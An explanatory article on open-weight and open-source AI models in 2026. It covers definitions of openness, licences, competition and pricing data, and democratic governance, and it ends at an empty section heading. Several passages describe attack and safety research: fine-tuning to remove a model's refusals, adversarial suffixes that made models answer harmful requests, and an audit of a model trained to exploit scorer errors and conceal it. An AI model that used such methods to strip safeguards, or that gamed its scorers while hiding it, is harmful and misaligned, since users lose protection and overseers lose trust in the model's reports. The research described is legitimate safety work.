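# Open-source AI and decentralised governance as policy goals: openness, safety and democratic control

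## What are open AI models and decentralised governance?

An open AI model is one that its developer publishes for others to download, run and modify. The developers of most of the best-known AI systems instead keep their models on their own servers, and customers send requests to them over the internet. There are several arrangements between these two, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about which serves the public best. Supporters of openness argue that it spreads power, lets outsiders examine the technology and helps smaller firms compete. Critics reply that once people hold copies of a capable model, nobody can monitor its use or recall it.

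Advocates of decentralised governance want decisions about AI to rest with many parties instead of a few companies. Some also want democratic control, meaning that the public decides, directly or through accountable institutions, how developers build AI and how people use it. Supporters often present publishing a model as a step in that direction. The size of that step depends on what the developer publishes and on what terms.

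### The parts of a model

A model starts as a plan of calculations, called an architecture, filled with random numbers. During training, computers run text and other data through the calculations and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the output comes close to what the developer wants. The resulting numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights needs only a fairly short program, the inference code, to use the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

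A company that downloads a model's weights can run the model inside its own network. Its data never reaches another firm's servers, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. But according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a user who has only the weights cannot identify the sources of the training text, check them for bias or copyright problems, or reproduce the model.

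For that, people need the other parts. Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, so someone with enough hardware can repeat the process or vary it. The training data lets a researcher search for a particular book, a private medical record, or the answers to a test that the model later passed. Some developers add checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training that help show when a skill or an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Documentation usually means a technical report and a model card, a short description of what the model can do and how it scored in tests. The developer writes these documents, so a reader who wants to verify the scores also needs the evaluation code and data.

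The licence sets what people may legally do with the released material. Under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences, anyone may use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. Some developers write their own, stricter terms. Software licences fit weights imperfectly, because weights are closer to data than to code. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a classification scheme from the Linux Foundation, recommends open-data licences for weights and treats the common practice of using software licences for them as an untested legal grey area.

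### Fine-tuning, distillation and training compute

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its behaviour for a small fraction of the original training cost. One popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to AI Central, an organisation can use this method to adapt a general model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end graphics processor. A hospital might use fine-tuning to teach a model its own terminology. Someone else might use it to remove a model's refusals, which are one kind of safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping someone cause harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, and companies that host a model can add others around it, such as filters on what users type.

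Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi used it for the smallest member of its K2 Horizon family, which has 0.9 billion weights. IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* lists separate teacher models for mathematics and code, for science and engineering, and for following instructions. Distillation can work with the teacher's answers alone, so a competitor who collects enough of them can copy some of a model's ability even if its developer keeps the weights secret.

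Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training the model. It is only a rough guide to ability, since a fine-tuned or distilled model can get most of its skill from computation that another company ran. Further training can still take a lot of compute. When Ai2, an American non-profit institute, resumed the last phase of training on its Olmo 3 model, it used 224 graphics processors for another 21 days, or about 113,000 processor-hours. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports a gain of more than 20 points on one test of following instructions and more than five on a mathematics competition.

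### From hosted access to open source

Closed models, whose weights stay with their developers, are at one end of the range. Customers get hosted access, meaning they use the model on someone else's servers, and the host can monitor, limit or end that use. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top public model since 9 November 2026, is a closed model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only to organisations that pass its verification programmes or buy through certain business products. A host can treat customers differently in this way because every request passes through its servers.

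Open-weight models fall between closed and fully open ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines them as models whose parameters the public can download, whether or not the data and code are also released. It stresses that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Much of the policy debate therefore concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. More than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) were open-weight in 2025, according to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's website.

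Open-source AI is the most open category. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. That information includes the provenance of all the data, how it was selected and filtered, and a list of what is publicly available or for sale, with directions for obtaining it. The same conditions apply to anyone who advertises "open source weights", so publishing weights under a free licence is not enough.

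*The Model Openness Framework* came out some months earlier, in March 2024, and has grades where the Initiative has a pass mark. Its 17 components fall into three cumulative classes:

| Class | What the developer must publish | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card | Running, changing and redistributing the model |
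| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, testing and running, and the evaluation data | Checking the developer's claims and debugging |
| I, Open Science | Also the training datasets, data-processing code, research paper and intermediate checkpoints | Reproducing the model and inspecting each stage |

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an April 2024 draft of the Initiative's definition adopted 11 of the framework's components. The framework grades how complete a release is, but it is as strict as the Initiative on licences, so Tse and colleagues are only half right to describe both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum. A component under a restrictive licence does not count, and a release whose weights carry such a licence does not reach even Class III.

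Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence lets most people use, modify and sell the model freely. A business that sells hosted access to language models must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". K3 therefore fails the Initiative's test on both its licence and its missing data information. Anyone can download K3, which is among the most capable Chinese models, but it is not an open model under the Linux Foundation's rules.

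OpenAI's gpt-oss models are more open. The company published two of them in August 2025, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, so businesses can use them without its permission. But OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the training text only as mostly English, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which is not enough information to build an equivalent model. Olmo 3 is at the open-source end of the range because it comes with its datasets, code and checkpoints, and a researcher can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the training data behind it.

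Fully open models have so far been relatively small. Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion weights. In September 2026 IFM released a K2 Horizon model with 375 billion, still less than a seventh of K3's size. MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses IFM, advertised it as part of the largest fully open family in history. Size is a crude measure, but the developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, have so far published weights at most. On 1 September 2026 the top four models in a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

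### The charge of openwashing

Openwashing means advertising a model as open, or as open source, while withholding parts or rights that the term implies. In August 2026, Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. K2 Horizon appeared a few weeks after that review. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes good management of open-source software, had made the same point about Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite, and named Olmo and the older Pythia as models that comply.

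Part of the problem with the label "open" is confusion. *The Model Openness Framework* observes that a developer may call a model open because of its licence, because anybody can download it, or because a lot of material comes with it, and a customer cannot tell which. But the label also has legal value. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the European Union's AI Act spares truly open-source models some documentation duties. The European Open Source AI Index ignores labels and checks each part of a model separately. For example, it has one entry for the data used to train the base model and another for the data used to train the version that users talk to.

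The charge does not apply to Moonshot. The programmer Simon Willison, who dislikes its licence, credits the company with consistently using the term "open weight" (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). IFM's record is slightly worse. In the card for its smallest K2 Horizon model, IFM called the model fully open and, in the same line, promised that the training data and code "will be made public". However, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* does link to training code and data for the largest model.

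Critics direct a version of the same complaint at the Open Source Initiative itself. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that a year after the definition appeared, the open-source advocates Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens remained unconvinced. The main objections in the wider community were that the definition does not require open training data, that "open source" may not apply to AI at all, and that stretching the term would make it meaningless. The dispute is about what counts as the source of a model. For ordinary software, it is the code in the form a programmer would choose for making changes. People can change a model without its training data by fine-tuning it, which favours a looser rule. The Open Source Initiative explains its choice in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires all the training data that a developer can legally share. Requiring all training data without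 exception would rule out, for example, any medical model trained on patients' records.

Under this compromise, a detailed description of the training data may be enough to build a similar model, but it is not enough for an auditor to determine whether a particular document was included.

### Releases since 2019

The argument over release is older than the current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. It released progressively larger versions until the full one came out in November. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within about a week. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced its own first reasoning model. Nvidia's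 shares lost almost a fifth of their value a few days later, and Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* credits R1 with setting off a wave of open-weight releases in China. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Moonshot published K3 on 27 July 2026, and Willison counted seven companies offering it that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

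### Who builds, who runs and who makes the rules

"Decentralised AI" may refer to who builds the AI, who runs it or who makes the rules for it. Publishing weights most directly affects who runs it. Until Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, only Moonshot could decide who used the model and for what. Afterwards, any organisation with the hardware could run a copy. That is still a small group, because serving or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, as Tse and colleagues point out. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, so a modest model can spread this kind of control much more widely than a powerful one.

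Releasing a model does not decentralise how it was built. One company trained K3, although others can now build on it. Full open source also lets others retrain a model from the data, if they can afford the compute. Ai2 alone decided what went into Olmo, which is fully open source. Decentralised development in the strict sense means that many parties build a model on separate hardware and no one owns the process. Researchers have begun to train models across many sites, but this is independent of openness, because a developer can train that way and keep the weights private, or train in a single data centre and publish everything.

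Tse and colleagues claim decentralised governance as a benefit of open weights, because more people gain influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. This is persuasive for evaluation and use, since a hospital with its own copy of a model can decide which safeguards to add. But the developer still makes the earlier decisions, such as whether to release a model and under what licence. Moonshot chose to publish K3 and wrote its licence, which is tighter than the one for K2 a year before. Meta published the weights of its Muse Spark model in October 2026 but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. No outsider had a vote in either case. Even when control over use is spread among a thousand hosts, it is not democratic if each sets its own terms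 in private.

A licence can also give governments a way to restrict a model's use. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that because large American hosts now need a contract with Moonshot, Washington could cut them off by putting the company on a sanctions list. Under a free licence, there would have been no such contract to forbid.

Governance can also be decentralised without open models. A legislature could place a closed model under a public regulator and still let the developer keep its weights private. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that leaves the communities that supplied the recordings in control of them. Such a licence is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's requirement that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose.

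## Do open models spread economic power over AI?

Economic power over AI is the ability to set its price, refuse a customer or keep competitors out. Closed developers have a good deal of it, because nobody else can supply their models without their agreement. Supporters of open models argue that publishing weights removes much of it. Critics answer that the scarce resources are chips, data and cloud services, and that large firms give models away only while it suits them. Parts of both arguments can be tested against prices and usage figures from 2026.

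### How published weights create competition

Any company with enough servers can sell access to an open-weight model under a free licence, while a closed model is sold only by its developer and sometimes a few chosen partners. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius and Together AI all offer access to Muse Spark Open, the model Meta published in October 2026. None of them paid to train it. Since they sell the same thing, a host that charges much more than its servers cost to run should lose business to a cheaper one, so the price should fall towards the cost of computing. Anthropic can include a margin for training in the price of Claude because no rival can sell Claude without Anthropic's consent.

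Customers can also switch between models, whether the models are open or closed. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to many developers' models, and changing models there takes one line of code, according to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Published weights add the option of keeping the model and changing the supplier. Users of Claude Fable 5 did not have that option in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend the model three days after its release. Access resumed on 1 July, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

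Open models help newcomers because someone else has already paid for the training. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports an estimate that the chip clusters needed just for the final training runs of some recent Chinese open-weight models cost $200 million to $300 million. A startup that begins with published weights can spend its money on fine-tuning and its product instead. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that anyone can build a harness, the software that turns a model into a usable tool, around an open model. Outside firms also build tools on closed models, but the provider can change the terms.

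How far open models spread economic power depends on the licence. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to Kimi K3, so Moonshot has some say over who competes with its own service. Z.ai published GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, so any host may sell access to it for less than Z.ai charges.

### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of the argument is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and hosted on Microsoft's website. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island*, instead credits Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Willison counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August.

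The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. They say customers can keep control of their data and of the skills they build into a model, and so avoid depending on one provider. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release, but maintain that openness helps defenders against cyberattacks. They want the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation. The letter gives no figures for its economic claims and does not commit any signatory to publishing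 a model.

Many of the signatories would profit if other companies published more weights. Free weights are what economists call a complement to chips and servers, because people use them together and a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out machines that contain them. Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten sell access to models that others paid to train. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that might otherwise pay much of their revenue to closed developers. DoorDash, a food delivery company, was already using open-weight models. Vercel also signed, so it has a stake in the trend shown in its own data.

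OpenAI's gain is harder to see, since its main products are closed models, but it gave up little by signing. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter's date that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called less capable open models "a public good". Anthropic's interest is just as plain, because its customers pay far more per token than anyone else's.

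The letter can be right despite the self-interest behind it, and some people who distrust Chinese open-weight models support part of its economic case. Two committees of the US House of Representatives were then investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. In a separate letter, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), their chairmen recognised that firms may choose these models for their lower cost and greater customisation, and to avoid relying on a few proprietary suppliers.

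### Prices, downloads and usage

Open-weight models are much cheaper to use than proprietary ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks and costs about a twelfth as much. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash, a less direct comparison, costs $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5 for GPT-5.5 (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saves millions.

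Competition among hosts is only one possible reason for these prices. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report written jointly with the committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state investment funds and subsidised computing, so some prices may be below cost. The prices of an American host running the same weights would be a better guide to what open models really cost, because it has to cover its own costs. Vercel's data don't allow that comparison, since Vercel values every request at the developer's published list price.

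Download counts support the same conclusion as prices. Fortune reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion cumulative downloads and displaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open family. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Downloads are weak evidence of use, since an automated system may fetch the same file many times and a programmer may never open it. Fine-tuning is stronger evidence because it takes more commitment. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites data in which Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That is a success for openness, but it also shows high concentration, because most new adaptations were based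 on one company's models.

Uren (2026) reports from the House committees' findings that, in August 2026, 60% of token requests from the United States on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Usage on OpenRouter is less concentrated than fine-tuning. In July, the five most used models came from five different Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Tunguz describes how the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi within a few months, and then to newer releases.

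Vercel's gateway shows how much less open models earn than their volume suggests:

| Developer | Share of tokens, June | Share of spending, June | Share of tokens, July | Share of spending, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese open-weight developers | 29% | under 4% | 36% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% | 30% | 65% |

The four are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the table counts them only as hosts of their own models. Their customers were buying hosted access from the developer, as Anthropic's customers do. DeepSeek might have attracted much the same traffic with a closed model at the same price. The published weights give its customers some protection against price rises, because another host could offer the same model for less.

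July was the first month in which open models earned noticeable revenue. Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 accounted for nearly all of the increase, and they charged more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Open weights therefore do not always mean low prices. Large models cost more to run, and a developer with a strong one can charge more for its own service, at least until other hosts can match it.

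### Why three American companies chose Chinese models

The House committees spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, through documents, written answers and briefings. All three companies said that they choose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete well on each.

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, is the clearest case of a newcomer saving the cost of training. It built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Quartz cites a report that the resulting product cost about a tenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor's executives said that Kimi had done best in their tests. Anysphere had been buying models from closed developers and could now sell a competing one. Its model is proprietary, though, so only Moonshot's contribution is open.

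Airbnb used Alibaba's models for customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". But Airbnb has also played down its dependence on Chinese models, telling CNBC that its AI work "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited" (Cheng 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*). Airbnb has reason to say so while under congressional investigation, but its statement fits Vercel's figures, in which businesses run cheap models alongside expensive ones.

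DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files for tampering. The price per token does not include the cost of these precautions, and the committees did not estimate what it costs a company to run an open model on its own machines, so the full saving is unknown. They still concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance, and recommended a national programme to build one.

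### What the usage figures leave out

Data from routers and gateways exclude anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. For this reason, the House committees warned that router spending data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models. Self-hosting is the use that depends most directly on published weights, and nobody has a good count of it.

Other omissions make open models' share look larger. OpenRouter's statistics don't include a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or somebody chatting with an assistant on a phone. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who can compare prices unusually easily. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) counted more than five million of them, with over 300 models to choose from. The 60% figure is thus a share of one marketplace, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise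 AI* makes the same reservation about Vercel's gateway.

A rise in token use can also reflect larger jobs rather than more customers. K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5 because customers gave it long agent tasks. Vercel found in June that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. That share is probably a better measure of how widely businesses had adopted these models than their 29% share of Vercel's tokens.

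### The case that openness helps large firms

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West set out the main critique in *Nature* in 2024. They examined the model, data, human labour, computing power and development frameworks that go into an AI system. They found that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but does not by itself change the concentration of power in the industry, because a few companies hold most of the other inputs. Those companies can even gain from giving tools away. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow are free frameworks for writing and training models, and engineers who learn them produce work that fits easily into Meta's or Google's systems.

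The evidence since then supports them most strongly on chips. Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group, looked for traces of the random numbers from which training starts, since these reveal the type of chip that generated them. Financial Express reports that the group concluded that four Chinese companies had trained six recent open-weight models, including K3, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Companies that go to such trouble to get one supplier's chips presumably have no good substitute. DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relays a report that Z.ai delayed releases after Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad. Whoever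 controls the chips can therefore slow the supply of open models, however permissive their licences are.

The evidence on data is more mixed. Newcomers still lack the text used to train the best open models. The House committees also found that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from distilling American closed models, an allegation that several of those developers deny. If it is true, some open models depend on the closed ones they compete with. But open weights also slightly weaken incumbents' control over data. According to Sequoia Capital, Western developers now use Chinese models to teach their own and to generate synthetic training data, and a firm such as Anysphere can keep what it learns from its users in its own model.

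Cloud companies seem to do well whether models are open or closed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer customers the weights of Muse Spark Open and can rent them the machines to run it. Smaller hosts have entered the business, but it is unclear whether they have taken much of it from the big three. Some customers can avoid the cloud entirely. Meta says that two Mac Studio desktop computers with the maximum memory can run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, though that setup suits a small office better than a large company.

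Free models can also harm other open developers. A startup that sells services around its own open model has to compete with Chinese models that are free to download. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing America's own open-source developers. Brookings notes that open-weight companies attract far less venture capital than OpenAI and Anthropic, though it points out that Linux and Android supported very profitable businesses. Competition from cheap Chinese models is a plausible reason for investors' caution, but even without it, developers would find it hard to recover the cost of training a model that customers can copy.

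### Meta's changes of policy

A further objection is that a company can give away one generation of a model and keep the next private. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut the company's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. Llama's licence still protected Meta by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but three months later Zuckerberg wrote that it would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

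In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) describes as a departure from Llama's open approach. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* followed in July, when the company was also promoting its own interface for developers to call the model. This weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, since a free copy of the weights could compete with that service. On 12 October Meta announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. Three days later it resumed publishing weights with a model one level below its best, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

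Commercial interest explains this sequence fairly well. Llama was behind its closed rivals, and Meta gave up little by releasing it. Meta became more protective when it had a model worth selling, then more willing to share that model once it had a better one. Safety may have mattered too, as Meta has said, but safety alone would not explain why it waited six months and then published within days of launching Wonder.

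The critics are therefore right that outsiders have no claim to the next generation of models. Llama's existing users kept their copies, but old weights lose their commercial value quickly. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of the tokens in July ran on models that had not been there six months earlier. Alibaba has since done the same as Meta. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights, which leaves developers who built on the most popular open family without a direct successor.

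Even so, open models remained available after Meta withdrew. Llama's share of routed traffic had fallen below 1% by August, and its former users could choose from several Chinese model families. Meta then returned with an open model that it advertised as a rival to them. Competition can replace an open developer that leaves, or draw one back, provided that enough strong companies still see an advantage in publishing their models. For most of 2026, nearly all of those companies were Chinese and subject to the same government.

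### Where competition has grown

Openness has had its clearest effect on hosting. A customer who wants K3 or Muse Spark Open can choose among companies that had no part in making it, and nothing comparable exists for Claude. Applications have benefited too, because a small company can now own and adapt the model at the centre of its product, as Anysphere has done. Many startups also thrive on closed models, but their suppliers can cut them off.

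The market for cheap, routine work has changed most visibly. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Closed developers compete for this work with small models. GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added in July. The effect of open weights is hard to separate from the effect of low prices, which closed developers can offer too.

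By the middle of 2026, open models had not ended the leading developers' dominance of revenue. Anthropic's average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers in July, up from 3.4 times in June. In programming, the largest use on the gateway, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money. K3 and GLM 5.2 did reduce the four largest closed developers' combined share of spending, which fell to 89% after seven months at 93% or more. But the capability gap has widened again since. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. An open model several months behind puts limited pressure on the price of the best closed model as long as customers pay most for the hardest work.

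There is little sign that open models have weakened the chip makers. Nvidia sells to the companies that train open models and to those that host them, so it has good reason to want more of both.

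## Do open models give the public more say over AI?

Developers often describe releasing a model as democratising AI. The British startup Stability AI did so after it let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and its motto was "AI by the people, for the people". The word "democratising" suggests that the public gains some control over the technology, which is different from getting lower prices or a wider choice of suppliers.

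Researchers use the word "democratise" just as loosely. According to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), 59% of the papers that used it did not explain how their work would democratise anything, and 75% did not say for what purpose. The stated goals were mostly to give more people access to the technology and let them use it without special training.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

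*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four uses of the word "democratising". A company may mean that more people can use AI, help develop it, share in its profits or influence its governance. Governance here covers decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be developed, used and shared.

Stable Diffusion let more people use AI image generation, because it ran on a consumer graphics card and they could make pictures at home without paying for each one. It also let more people develop the technology. Google researchers had described a way of cloning styles in generated images but withheld their code because they feared people would use it to mislead viewers. Within 11 days, an outsider had rebuilt the technique on top of Stable Diffusion. They then published it, which defeated the purpose of Google's decision to withhold the code.

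Releasing a model's weights can also share profits. Anysphere earns money from a coding model that it built on Moonshot's free weights. But this helps only people with a business to build, not someone who loses a job to automation. Seger and colleagues have broader measures in mind, such as taxation or a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever passed a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output.

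The release of Stable Diffusion was not an example of democratic governance. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, defended the company's releases by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was itself unelected, and it made the decision to release the model. Seger and colleagues point out that Mostaque was talking about spreading control and did not address who should make such a decision, or how.

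They conclude that governance comes first, and that wider access is democratic only if the people it affects would choose it through a process they accept as fair. They think those people would sometimes choose restrictions, as societies do for certain medicines. If a company means only that everyone can have its model, they would prefer it to say "broad accessibility".

A supporter of openness can dispute this ranking. Democracies do not put every freedom to a vote, and the right to run a program on one's own computer might be one of those exempt freedoms, like the right to own a printing press. Seger and colleagues partly allow for this argument, since they count constitutional protections for individuals among democratic methods. The argument is stronger for a model that writes poems than for one that could help someone make a weapon.

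### What outsiders can check with the weights

People who want to influence AI need reliable information about it, and much of that has to come from someone other than the developer. When outside researchers test a hosted model, the host can add hidden instructions or filters, replace the model between tests, or close their accounts. If the model refuses to answer a question, researchers often cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

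A researcher who has a model's weights can work without anyone's permission. She can calculate the exact probability the model gives to any piece of text, examine the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change the weights to see what happens. Her copy of the model is fixed, so others can repeat her tests. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and that some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights.

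Researchers can use a model's exact probabilities to measure how much of a book it has memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues fed short passages from books into open-weight models and calculated how likely each model was to continue word for word. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had a better than even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly. It had memorised far less of most other books. This result matters to authors and courts, but hosted services rarely give out the probabilities that the method requires.

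Open weights can also expose flaws in closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a small open model, to find strings of apparent nonsense that made it answer harmful requests. The weights let them calculate which change to a string would most increase the chance of a compliant answer. Many of the strings also worked on OpenAI's closed models, though seldom on Anthropic's. The companies learned of a shared weakness, but a criminal with a copy of Vicuna could have found it the same way.

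The most direct comparison of access comes from an experiment on a closed model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had only hosted access, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits what the two kinds of access allow. It does not show how the first three teams would have done with the weights alone, which is all that most open releases provide.

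### What stays hidden without the training data

Cooper and colleagues could show that a text was in the training data only where the model had memorised it. A model that cannot recite a book may still have been trained on it. Users also cannot learn from the weights whose judgements shaped the model's opinions. Nor can they learn what the developer's hosted service does with their messages, because the logs and filters are outside the model.

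Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, by its director James Landay, in August 2026, shortly after the open letter on open weights. Landay agrees with the letter's instinct but calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". Without the training data, he says, researchers cannot study how a model came by its cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. They can only observe the finished model and guess. He argues that if "open" just means "downloadable", the world swaps one set of closed laboratories for another.

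His institute uses the top class of the Linux Foundation's openness framework as its standard, but would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself. This is close to the Open Source Initiative's compromise.

Landay also wants people to be able to run AI on their own machines, move their data between services and verify who built an AI agent and whom it serves. He thinks universities should build leading systems because they can plan beyond a product cycle and publish work for others to check. A university institute could benefit from that conclusion, and the cost of training such systems would be a serious obstacle.

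He is right about what outsiders need for an audit but goes too far in suggesting that full openness lets anyone hold a model accountable. Someone who finds a bias in Olmo's published data can publicise it, or retrain the model if she can pay for the processors, but she can't make Ai2 change Olmo.

### Tools that nobody can withdraw

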